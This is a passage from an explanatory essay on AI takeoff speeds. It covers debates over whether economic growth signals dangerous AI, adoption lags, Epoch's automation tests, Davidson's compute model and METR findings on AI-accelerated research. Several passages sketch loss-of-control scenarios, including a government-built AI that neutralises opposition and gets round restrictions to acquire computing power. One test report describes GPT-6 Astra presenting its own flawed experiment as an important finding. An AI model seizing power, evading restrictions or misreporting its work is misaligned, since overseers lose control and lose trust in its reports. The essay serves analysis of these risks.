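| Period | UK population growth per year | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
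| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

These rates look tiny today, but Christiano thought even 0.14% was very fast for the time. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000. Common estimates, which he called somewhat made up, put the increase at around 50-fold. An observer of Britain would therefore have seen unusually fast growth well before the factories. Economic historians who have reconstructed old national accounts also trace Europe's lead over Asia back to the late Middle Ages.

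Kokotajlo replied by citing estimates that growth in world output reached 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. He thought that was when an observer could first have been confident that a faster era had begun, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. He discounted an earlier burst of growth around 1350 as recovery from disasters. Christiano objected that growth was still unusually fast over a period long enough to include both the disasters and the recovery.

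Kokotajlo's own figures support Christiano here. They show world output growing by about 0.27% a year between 1400 and 1700, roughly four times its average rate over the first thousand years AD. But the evidence for all comparisons with antiquity is very thin. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, every Maddison Project estimate for the year 1 comes from a single 2009 paper, whose data included only one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt between the mid-first and mid-second centuries.

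The table also partly supports Kokotajlo. Spain conquered the largest empire in the Americas, but Spain's population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than it had before. Someone using growth rates to predict the conquerors would have picked Britain but not Spain. The case is only a loose match for AI, because disease, rather than anything the Europeans had invented, did much of the killing in the Americas. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the comparison, and said he could not find a good historical counterpart to losing control of an AI.

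Christiano and Kokotajlo ended up fairly close. Christiano translated the history into modern terms as American output doubling in 15 years (nearly 5% average annual growth) and then again in 7 (about 10%), with events becoming clearly crazy during the second doubling. He said this would not surprise him. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first. He also said that the Industrial Revolution supported his view less than he had thought, though he still considered faster scenarios plausible, including ones with less warning from growth.

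### Why harm can outrun benefits

Kokotajlo expected dangerous AI to come before economic growth, partly because growth needs AI in so many places. Jones has since reached a similar conclusion from his work on weak links. In a June interview for a Stanford podcast (McDowell 2026), he added that strengthening most of a chain's links does little, but breaking one makes the whole chain useless.

The formula for combining tasks gives the same result. Suppose an economy has twenty equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half. Increasing the output of one task a hundredfold raises total output by about 5%, while reducing it a hundredfold cuts total output by about 83%.

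Jones's examples were attacks on the electricity grid and the financial system, and he thought Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could already match the best human hackers. Real economies can limit such damage with backups and repairs. Even a complete week-long shutdown would cost a country only about 2% of its annual output, so an attack would have to be severe or long-lasting to cause a point of no return.

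The asymmetry changed Jones's view of his research with Tonetti. Their simulations had reassured him at first, because slow growth seemed to give people twenty or thirty years to adapt. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarizing one of their talks, also suggested that a 75-year delay before explosive growth may leave time to deal with AI's existential risks. By June, Jones said he was probably more worried than he had been a year earlier, because weak links delay the benefits without delaying the harm.

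His argument applies better to destruction than to takeover. An attacker can cut off a city's electricity by breaking one link, but an AI that wants to run a country has to keep most of the links working. Weak links could therefore protect people from some of Kokotajlo's scenarios while making large accidents and attacks more likely. An attack on the grid would at least show up as a fall in output figures, while a quiet loss of control might not show up in them.

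If harm can come first, governments cannot wait for faster growth before they spend money on safety. In slides from May 2026, Jones estimated the value of preventing a 1% chance of death for everyone. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, this justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year. He noted that the calculation leaves out how much risk the money would remove. Still, he thought it easy to justify $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of American GDP.

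### Alarm without growth

Much of the profitability argument still holds. Companies may sell very profitable AI for years before economic growth speeds up, and people can be alarmed by what they see AI do, whatever the growth figures. Kokotajlo described a world in which new technology takes several years to spread, so growth stays near 3% until long after the point of no return, then jumps to 300%. But almost everyone is already worried, because weaker AI has produced extremely profitable products and research is visibly speeding up. There have also been smaller failures to learn from. By Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

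Kokotajlo also imagined the reverse, in which a government takes over the country's main computing centres and uses them to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralises its opposition. But because it is too expensive to transform the economy, and has to get round restrictions and acquire more computing power, world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff under the test, although the growth comes after the point of no return.

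He proposed judging a takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. A takeoff would count as slower if people had already seen smaller failures, many were worried, several projects were competing, their AI systems were of different kinds, and the world was already changing in strange ways. This measure captures what people want to know, but it is less precise than a growth rate, which observers could simply look up. Two observers could disagree for years about whether a failure counted as a warning.

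Kokotajlo accepted that, as a quantitative measure, the market value of leading AI companies is significantly better than world output. Investors can respond to a product as soon as they expect it to make money, well before it has changed how most firms work. He still did not think it a great measure. Share prices reveal little about secret government projects, and high profits do not show whether an AI is under control.

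Alarm also has to reach decision-makers and be about the right problem. Voters who lose their jobs to an AI may demand better unemployment insurance and never ask how its developers test it. In Kokotajlo's scenarios, officials can be very worried about AI and still accept false assurances that a particular system is safe.

Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano had read the essay and still expected growth to come first. Christiano told him that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist. In the example with dates, if the useful AI of 2030 needs one year to spread instead of five, growth speeds up in 2031, three years before the point of no return.

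## Slow adoption or missing ability

Christiano's forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt useful AI, and the record so far looks discouraging for it. AI now does very well on tests of professional skill, yet most companies show little gain from using it. Linford (2026) reports in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

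Either firms are slow to use what AI can already do, or AI still lacks an ability that most jobs need. Slow adoption is a problem for Christiano's argument, because a precursor could be very valuable in principle and still not raise output before a much stronger system replaced it. A missing ability is consistent with his argument, because he never claimed that an AI unable to do most jobs would transform the economy. But this defence works only if the ability arrives gradually. If it arrived all at once, the earnings would too, as Yudkowsky expects.

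### Patel's case that AI would be easy to hire

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, host Dwarkesh Patel argues that slow adoption is an excuse, or "cope for missing capabilities". He thinks an AI as able as an office worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what the company's other AI workers had already learned. Employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model can run as many more as it likes. Since firms hire people despite these problems, Patel thinks they would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if it were as good.

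He took a comparison from Byrnes, who expects a different, brain-like kind of AI. Byrnes asked how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and said that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Immigrants learn the local software, find customers and perhaps start businesses, and nobody redesigns the country's firms before they arrive.

"Immediately" is too strong, since a foreign doctor may need years to get a licence. Immigrants can also sign contracts, own companies and answer for their mistakes in court, while an AI needs a person or a firm to do these things for it. Byrnes could reply that plenty of people would lend their names to a business that an AI ran well, and that such a business would take customers from slower rivals. That seems right for software or consulting, but much less so for medicine.

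The comparison is also about AGI, whereas Christiano's argument depends on the AI systems that come before it. An AI that can do 80% of an accountant's work cannot simply take the accountant's job the way an immigrant could. The firm has to divide the work differently, decide who checks what, and perhaps reorganise the department. These earlier systems may therefore spread more slowly than AGI would. If so, Patel's argument implies that AI's economic effect would be more sudden, the opposite of what Christiano's argument requires.

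Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed why laboratories employ people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a worker meets a hundred such small problems a day, so training a model for each one would cost more than it saved. A person learns to handle them from experience and a few comments.

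Patel also took the AI companies' behaviour as evidence. They pay for simulated workplaces where models practise using web browsers and spreadsheets, and he argued that most of this would be pointless if they expected to have a model that could learn these skills by itself. He partly accepted the objection that teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, even if every copy could.

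Like Christiano, Patel doubts there will be a sudden jump. He expected companies to release an early form of on-the-job learning within a year, then take another five to ten years to reach a human level. He also expected rivals to copy each advance quickly. He guessed that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all office work. If he is right, earnings will grow along with ability, and the most lucrative skill will develop gradually.

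### Amodei on fast but not instant diffusion

In February 2026 Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Any developer can easily set it up, but start-ups and keen individual programmers still take up a new product many months before a large company that sells food does.

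A large company's lawyers have to approve the tool, its security and compliance staff have to check it, and somebody has to set up accounts for everyone. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to people two levels below them, and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei said that some customers shorten their usual purchasing procedures because the tool is so useful, and that they move much faster than they did when Anthropic sold them only raw access to its models.

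He attributed slow adoption to the models' limits as well as to customers. If AI matching Nobel Prize winners already existed, he said, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know. He also thought models needed to become more reliable at operating an ordinary computer, and that this was holding back deployment. Both men therefore agreed that the AI of early 2026 wasn't good enough, but they disagreed about what would happen once it was.

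Patel accepted only a slight slowdown. Amodei had a hunch that AI at that level would exist within one to three years, but was much less sure when the revenue would follow. He thought trillions of dollars might come one or two years after that, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. Some benefits would take even longer to arrive. He pointed out that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine appeared.

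They also disagreed about how much learning on the job matters. Patel employs video editors who spend months learning his audience's taste. He has tried using AI to find the best clips in a transcript and rates its work about seven out of ten, but he cannot coach it as he would an employee. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain about this, because a coding assistant can read a company's whole codebase at once and pick up what a new employee might need six months to learn. Patel answered that few other jobs have such a complete written record.

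Programming is a poor guide to other work for both sides of the argument, because AI's skills are strongest there and programmers are unusually quick to try new tools. Amodei estimated a modest total speedup from coding models, perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He also warned that an AI can write 90% of a company's code without removing anything close to 90% of the need for programmers.

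Uncertainty about diffusion also affects investment. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of annual revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less than his forecasts of AI's ability would suggest, and accepts that Anthropic may be unable to serve all its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its list of publications, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Some AI revenue may therefore be low because sellers lack chips, even if the models are good and customers are ready to buy.

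### Whether the lag shrinks smoothly

Amodei's lag of a year or two applies to very capable AI. Christiano argued in 2018 that lags would shrink gradually as AI improved toward that level. Yudkowsky replied that most of the lag he had in mind came from slow customers, regulators and the bureaucracy of companies and countries, which do not speed up just because a model improves. A hospital may need the same approvals for a brilliant model as for a good one. On his view, the lag stays long for every system that a company sells, then stops mattering once an AI can build its own factories without anyone's approval.

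Christiano's version can also produce a sudden effect. Suppose a new generation of AI appears every two years, starting in 2026, and each takes some time to affect the economy. The lags are invented.

| AI available in | Lag if it falls by six months a year | Effect arrives | Lag if it falls by a year each year | Effect arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 years | 2032 | 6 years | 2032 |
| 2028 | 5 years | 2033 | 4 years | 2032 |
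| 2030 | 4 years | 2034 | 2 years | 2032 |
| 2032 | 3 years | 2035 | none | 2032 |

If each year's models take six months less to adopt than the previous year's, six years of technical progress reach the economy in three. If they take a full year less, all six years of progress arrive at once, although neither the technology nor the lag has jumped, and nobody sees what the 2026 model would have done for the economy by itself. For Christiano's answer to work, the lag has to shrink slowly or already be short. A one-year lag can bunch together at most about one year's progress, while a ten-year lag can bunch together as much as ten. So the current lag matters even if firms will adopt AI faster later.

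### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, even if the models are excellent, because people and organisations have to change first. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal, and argues that in some fields the use of a technology trails its invention by decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

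One of their examples is a tool that Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. A hospital that took two years to test this tool would have looked like a slow adopter, but the delay would have been justified. Some of the lag in adoption exists because nobody can tell from a vendor's figures whether a tool has the claimed ability.

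In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, gave a version of this view that takes AI's potential very seriously. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators could work differently, which means the lag is partly a choice by governments. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though these are already safer than human drivers.

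Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do when its answers are easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence of missing ability from the people best known for arguing that adoption is slow. They may well be right about both, in which case AI earns little now because it cannot do enough, and slow adoption will limit its earnings for some time even once it can do more.

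### The productivity J-curve

A firm's results may also look flat or even get worse while it is adopting AI energetically. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a technology as broad as electricity or AI has to retrain people, rewrite procedures and rearrange departments. Statisticians would count a new machine as an investment, but they mostly count this work only as a cost.

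Suppose a firm's 100 workers sell $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the business around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten people are producing something valuable. Then everyone goes back to making goods, and the redesigned firm sells $12 million a year. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but the true gain is a fifth. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% higher than the official level if it included the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

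If AI follows a productivity J-curve, growth would look worst when firms were preparing hardest, so the statistics would be a poor guide to whether takeoff is coming. This explanation is a little too convenient, because one would also expect flat productivity from a technology that doesn't work. But the J-curve predicts that firms should be spending a lot on reorganisation and that those that started earliest should already be pulling ahead, which one would not expect if AI were useless.

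Electrification is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power at the end of the century, as the economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade. Many factories had at first replaced their steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts, which gained them fairly little. The big improvement came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Many owners put off this change until the old building was no longer worth keeping.

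The forty years that factories took to adopt electricity are a poor forecast for AI, since a firm does not need a new building to change how it handles invoices. Electricity also became much cheaper during those decades, so some factory owners were sensibly waiting for a better product. This standard example of slow diffusion is therefore partly an example of missing ability.

### Tests that remove the obstacles

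One way to separate the two explanations is to test AI where nothing prevents its use. Epoch AI did this with its own work. It is a small organisation that wants to find out whether AI can do its jobs, and it needs no regulator's permission to use a model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

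Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. They add that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style and still designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. A person would have had to revise or reject both pieces of work.

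Hong (2026) reports similar results from a newer round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met Epoch's employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Someone who looked only at the index would expect both models to be equally useful, and might blame slow adoption by customers if one of them sold badly.

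Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But models tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work. A worker who cannot tell good work from bad needs a supervisor, whose time offsets much of the saving. This is a milder version of the problem with Yudkowsky's self-driving car that still needs a driver, since fixing a mediocre draft takes an editor less time than writing a new one.

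Epoch began using AI for one task with little delay once a model was good enough. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The task is simple and Epoch is an organisation that studies AI, so a bank would take longer. Still, Epoch's experience fits Patel's claim that firms will use AI quickly once it can do the whole of something they need.

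Tasks that look ordinary can take surprisingly long to reach that point. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher who had tried to automate his own work earlier in 2026 described asking an AI to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites. It copied part of the text but handled the footnotes badly. He gave a 10% chance that AI would do the whole job, though slowly, by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

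The Remote Labor Index is a broader test that gives AI agents freelance projects clients once paid professionals to do, such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

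No client has to trust the agent in this test, and no legal department has to approve it, so the failures measure ability alone. In 2025 that was strong evidence for Patel, because slow adoption can't explain why an AI fails 97% of freelance projects. The evidence is weaker now, because the index shows that AI can do a large amount of work that many clients may still be paying people to do.

But the score probably overstates how ready AI is for real clients. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that reviewers made sure each project's instructions and files were complete, whereas a human freelancer often has to work out what the client wants. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls the model "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that most jobs involve much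 more than that. Even within that definition, he found that the model still falls well behind people on parts of many tasks.

### Adoption, hours saved and firm size

Figures on usage are harder to interpret, because people can use AI every day without their firms reorganising around it. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, which is fast by historical standards. In a November 2024 survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that American workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%.

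If time savings have doubled along with use, AI now saves about 3% of all working hours. That would add roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over two years, if people used the saved time productively. Revenue per worker is flat in Apollo's figures, which suggests that many firms do not yet get more output from the time saved. This is consistent with a lag in reorganising work.

But the workers may also be wrong about the time they save. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 20% figure is out of date, but people's impressions are probably still unreliable.

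Flat profit margins are even weaker evidence about which explanation is right. If every firm in an industry uses the same AI to cut its costs, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and margins stay where they were. Revenue per worker can stay flat for the same reason, if prices fall as fast as output per worker rises.

The gap between start-ups and large firms is better evidence of slow adoption, since both can buy Claude Code on the same day. Legal checks, budgets and training explain much of the gap. Missing ability probably explains some of it, because a start-up's small new codebase is easier for a model to work on than a bank's forty-year-old systems. Amodei described a gap of many months, not decades. A delay of that size would not keep lucrative precursors from affecting the economy if they exist for several years before takeoff.

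Start-ups also offer a check on the claim that large organisations are to blame, because they have no old departments to reorganise. If AI can already do most office work and established firms are merely slow, small AI-run rivals should be taking their customers. Patel asked Amodei where the flood of new software was, given how many people were starting projects with Claude Code, and said he did not see it. That was early in the year, when Amodei put the speedup at no more than a fifth. A lack of AI-run rivals in software, marketing or design would suggest that AI still lacks some necessary ability. It would be weak evidence in law or medicine, where the rules bind new firms too.

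To settle the question, researchers would have to record when a model first does a task to an employer's standard and when most employers with that task start using AI for it. Epoch's chart is one entry in such a record, which would need hundreds, from hospitals and food companies as well as AI researchers. It would also help to track the use of a single model after its release. If use keeps growing for years while the model and its price stay the same, customers are still catching up with what it can do. If use rises mainly when a better model comes out, ability was the limit. Companies replace their models every few months, so researchers would have to follow the few customers who keep an old one.

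## How long lucrative AI would last before takeoff

Slow adoption undermines Christiano's forecast only if takeoff comes before firms catch up. The deployment lag is the time between when AI can do a job and when firms widely use it for that job. The capability window is the time between the first very lucrative AI and takeoff-level AI. A ten-year lag would do little harm to the forecast if the window lasted thirty years, but even a one-year lag would be too long if the window lasted six months.

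### The window and the lag

Suppose a precursor could raise world output by 20% once every firm that stood to gain was using it, and that it spreads evenly over five years. If takeoff-level AI arrives after one year, adoption is a fifth complete and has raised output by about 4%. With ordinary growth of 3%, world output grows about 7% that year, not much faster than in 2021, when it rebounded after the first Covid lockdowns.

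A first-year output gain of 4% may be too high an estimate, because most new tools catch on slowly at first. If adoption grows with the square of the time elapsed, only 4% of it happens in the first year, and output rises 0.8%.

The same arithmetic gives the minimum length of the window for a slow takeoff. Ordinary growth raises output by about 12.6% over four years, so AI has to raise it by a further 78% for output to double. A precursor is weaker than takeoff-level AI, so even a very good one could at most roughly double output if everybody used it. Firms must therefore complete nearly four fifths of adoption before takeoff. That takes almost four years with a five-year adoption lag, and about nine months with a one-year lag. These are minimum figures, since real precursors would start out much weaker.

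### The sonic boom

Kokotajlo used the term "sonic boom" for a scenario in which AI research tools help to build better ones very quickly. By the time a tool good enough to push world growth above 3% has done so, researchers have already built a series of better tools, at least one of which can bring about a point of no return soon after it appears. The name comes from supersonic aeroplanes, which outrun their own noise, so people on the ground hear nothing until a single bang.

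Suppose the first generation of tools takes 12 months to develop and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Total development time is then 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 24 however many generations there are. If firms need three years to adopt a new tool, every generation will have been developed before they finish adopting the first.

In Kokotajlo's scenario where growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, the acceleration comes from self-driving cars and robots that engineers built years earlier. By then, the newest AI has already produced swarms of microscopic robots. This can happen even if the lag between invention and economic effect stays the same, because the time between generations of technology shrinks. Customers might lengthen the lag by waiting, since few firms would reorganise around a tool that will be obsolete in six months.

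The scenario fails if something slow, such as training runs or chip shortages, limits each generation. If every generation after the first takes at least six months, five generations take 36 months, and firms have time to adopt the first.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* does not rely on such acceleration. As the toy economy in the first section showed, an AI sector that grows at a steady but very high rate can stay too small to notice until just before it dominates. A reply under the post, evidently by Christiano, accepts much of this. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, to 40–50%. Almost all of the fast cases he had in mind were close to the line between slow and fast, and he gave a sudden leap a probability of under 10%.

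He also thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year, and threefold is roughly the dividing line in the toy economy. At threefold a year, AI would take a little over four years to go from 1% of human output to matching it. At tenfold a year, it would take two.

Christiano expected this growth to slow because people and AI would need each other for a while, the stock of computers and other equipment would grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers, and investment could not keep multiplying once it reached hundreds of billions of dollars. But he saw AI research as an important force in the other direction. If half of all AI labour goes into it, progress could speed up when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. Two million AI workers would be less than a tenth of 1% of the world's workforce.

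### Davidson's estimate

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. People earn about half of the world's $100 trillion output, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year. He thought a starting point of 5% would be too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it.

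Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute, the computing used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was possible.

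He acknowledged that the evidence for this gap is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about 90,000 times in total. Extrapolating "heroically" from data on human brains and IQ, he estimated a gap of only 10 to 100 times.

In the model, money, chips and algorithms all increase effective compute, and each helps the others grow. When AI becomes impressive enough, investors pay for larger training runs. The resulting AI does part of the research on algorithms and chips, so each dollar buys more effective compute. It also does part of the work in the wider economy, which raises output and leaves more money for the next training run.

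| Davidson's method | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Fuller model, with people doing all the research | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI doing a growing share | 5 |
| Median after varying all the assumptions | 3 |

The simple calculation divides four factors of ten by half a factor of ten a year. The median in the last row is lower than Davidson's single best guess, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work and partly because the gap cannot be very large if human-level AI turns out to be easy to train. The model gave a 10% chance that the window is shorter than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it is longer than 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out abrupt jumps in ability and delays in training and deploying AI.

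Astral Codex Ten points out that every number in the model is at best an educated guess. The blogger found it easy to move the dates by changing the inputs in the online version, but hard to get rid of the explosion in AI progress. One way to do so was to assume that extra AI researchers add almost nothing because they get in one another's way.

Another was to assume much stronger bottlenecks. Davidson's bottleneck setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, while Jones and Tonetti used 0.3. If people move to the remaining tasks, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by up to eight at Davidson's value and by about 2.7 at Jones and Tonetti's.

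### Adding the lag to the model

Davidson gave most of his results in terms of what AI can do rather than its effect on output. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his work, estimates that unlimited AI workers would raise output only about fourfold without more machines and buildings. Regulation could also separate AI's abilities from its economic impact. The impact would be slow, even after a fast jump in ability, if governments kept AI out of the economy and lifted the restrictions over decades, but very sudden if they kept it out until an AI overpowered them.

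To add a deployment lag to his figures, suppose that AI's share of cognitive tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% during the window, and that once AI can do a task, its use for that task spreads evenly through firms over a fixed period. The last two columns below show how much of the world's cognitive work firms have handed over to AI by the end of the window.

| Length of window | Chance in the model that it is no longer than this | With a two-year lag | With a five-year lag |
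|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| 2.9 years | 50% | 72% | 35% |
| 12.5 years | 90% | 94% | 84% |

In the middle case with a five-year lag, firms have handed AI work worth about 17% of world output. That would add five to six percentage points to annual growth, which almost everyone would notice, but it is much less than is needed to double output in four years. The shortest window gives a similar growth rate for less than ten months, so it might show up in only one year's figures. These estimates count only the pay of the people AI replaces, and output would rise further as those people found other work.

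The *Takeoff speeds report* also divides the time each doubling of world output took by the time the next one took. If output doubled in eight years and then again in one, the ratio would be eight. None of the five doublings since 1913 had a ratio above two to the doubling before it, and the four before that had ratios between two and three. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four on the way to very fast growth, and put the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20%.

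Davidson's model also leaves out data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may differ at the leading companies. If data matters this much, AI researchers working only on algorithms may speed up progress less than Davidson's model implies, and the window before takeoff would be longer.

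### Whether research or other work goes first

The length of this period may also depend on which work AI takes over first. If AI speeds up AI research long before it can do most office jobs, the tools will improve while ordinary firms have barely begun to use them. If AI can do office jobs first, firms will have useful AI for years before the fastest progress begins.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect ordinary work to be automated before research or at about the same time. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks. The others involved handling samples, using instruments or directing studies. An AI that could do all 14, they argue, could also do most other jobs, so waves of automation would disrupt labour markets before growth became explosive.

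They add that there is more money in ordinary work than in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and most of its benefits go to people other than the firm that paid for it.

The usual reply is that AI research is easier to automate than other work. It takes place on computers, so it doesn't need the lab work that medical science does. AI developers understand this job better than any other, and they can train models on years of their own code and experiments. No regulator has to approve the change, and mistakes are less serious than in surgery because a bad idea only leads to a failed experiment.

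AI researchers also earn a lot. Even the general AI in the earlier example, which cost $800 an hour at first, would be cheaper than a researcher who earns $2 million a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $1,000 an hour. And a company that uses AI to improve its own models can benefit from the research without selling it.

Erdil and Barnett have a stronger argument about computing. If research needs experiments as well as ideas, a million AI researchers will soon run short of chips, and getting more chips means automating factories and their suppliers. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, improvement through software alone would stop after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

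Recent evidence favours the view that AI research speeds up early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report on Anthropic in early November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI ability was improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. Meanwhile, revenue per worker at most large companies was flat. AI can shorten the window without fully replacing researchers, so Erdil and Barnett could be right about full automation and still underestimate how soon progress speeds up.

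The doubling may instead come from the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of blog comments begun in 2024, notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about the same amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers for that. Anthropic's later speedup might be the same change arriving a year late, in which case it would happen once and not build on itself. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of ability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared.

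Davidson partly changed his mind after the METR report. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the feedback into three links: better AI does more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the third a bit stronger.

The evidence on the middle link, where experiments may run short of computing, moved him only slightly. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in computing, which rules out the most extreme bottlenecks but not a limit at several times today's pace. He shifted strongly towards expecting AI research to be fully automated soon, and moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards, which he says "could still go either way".

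### How fast ability has been rising

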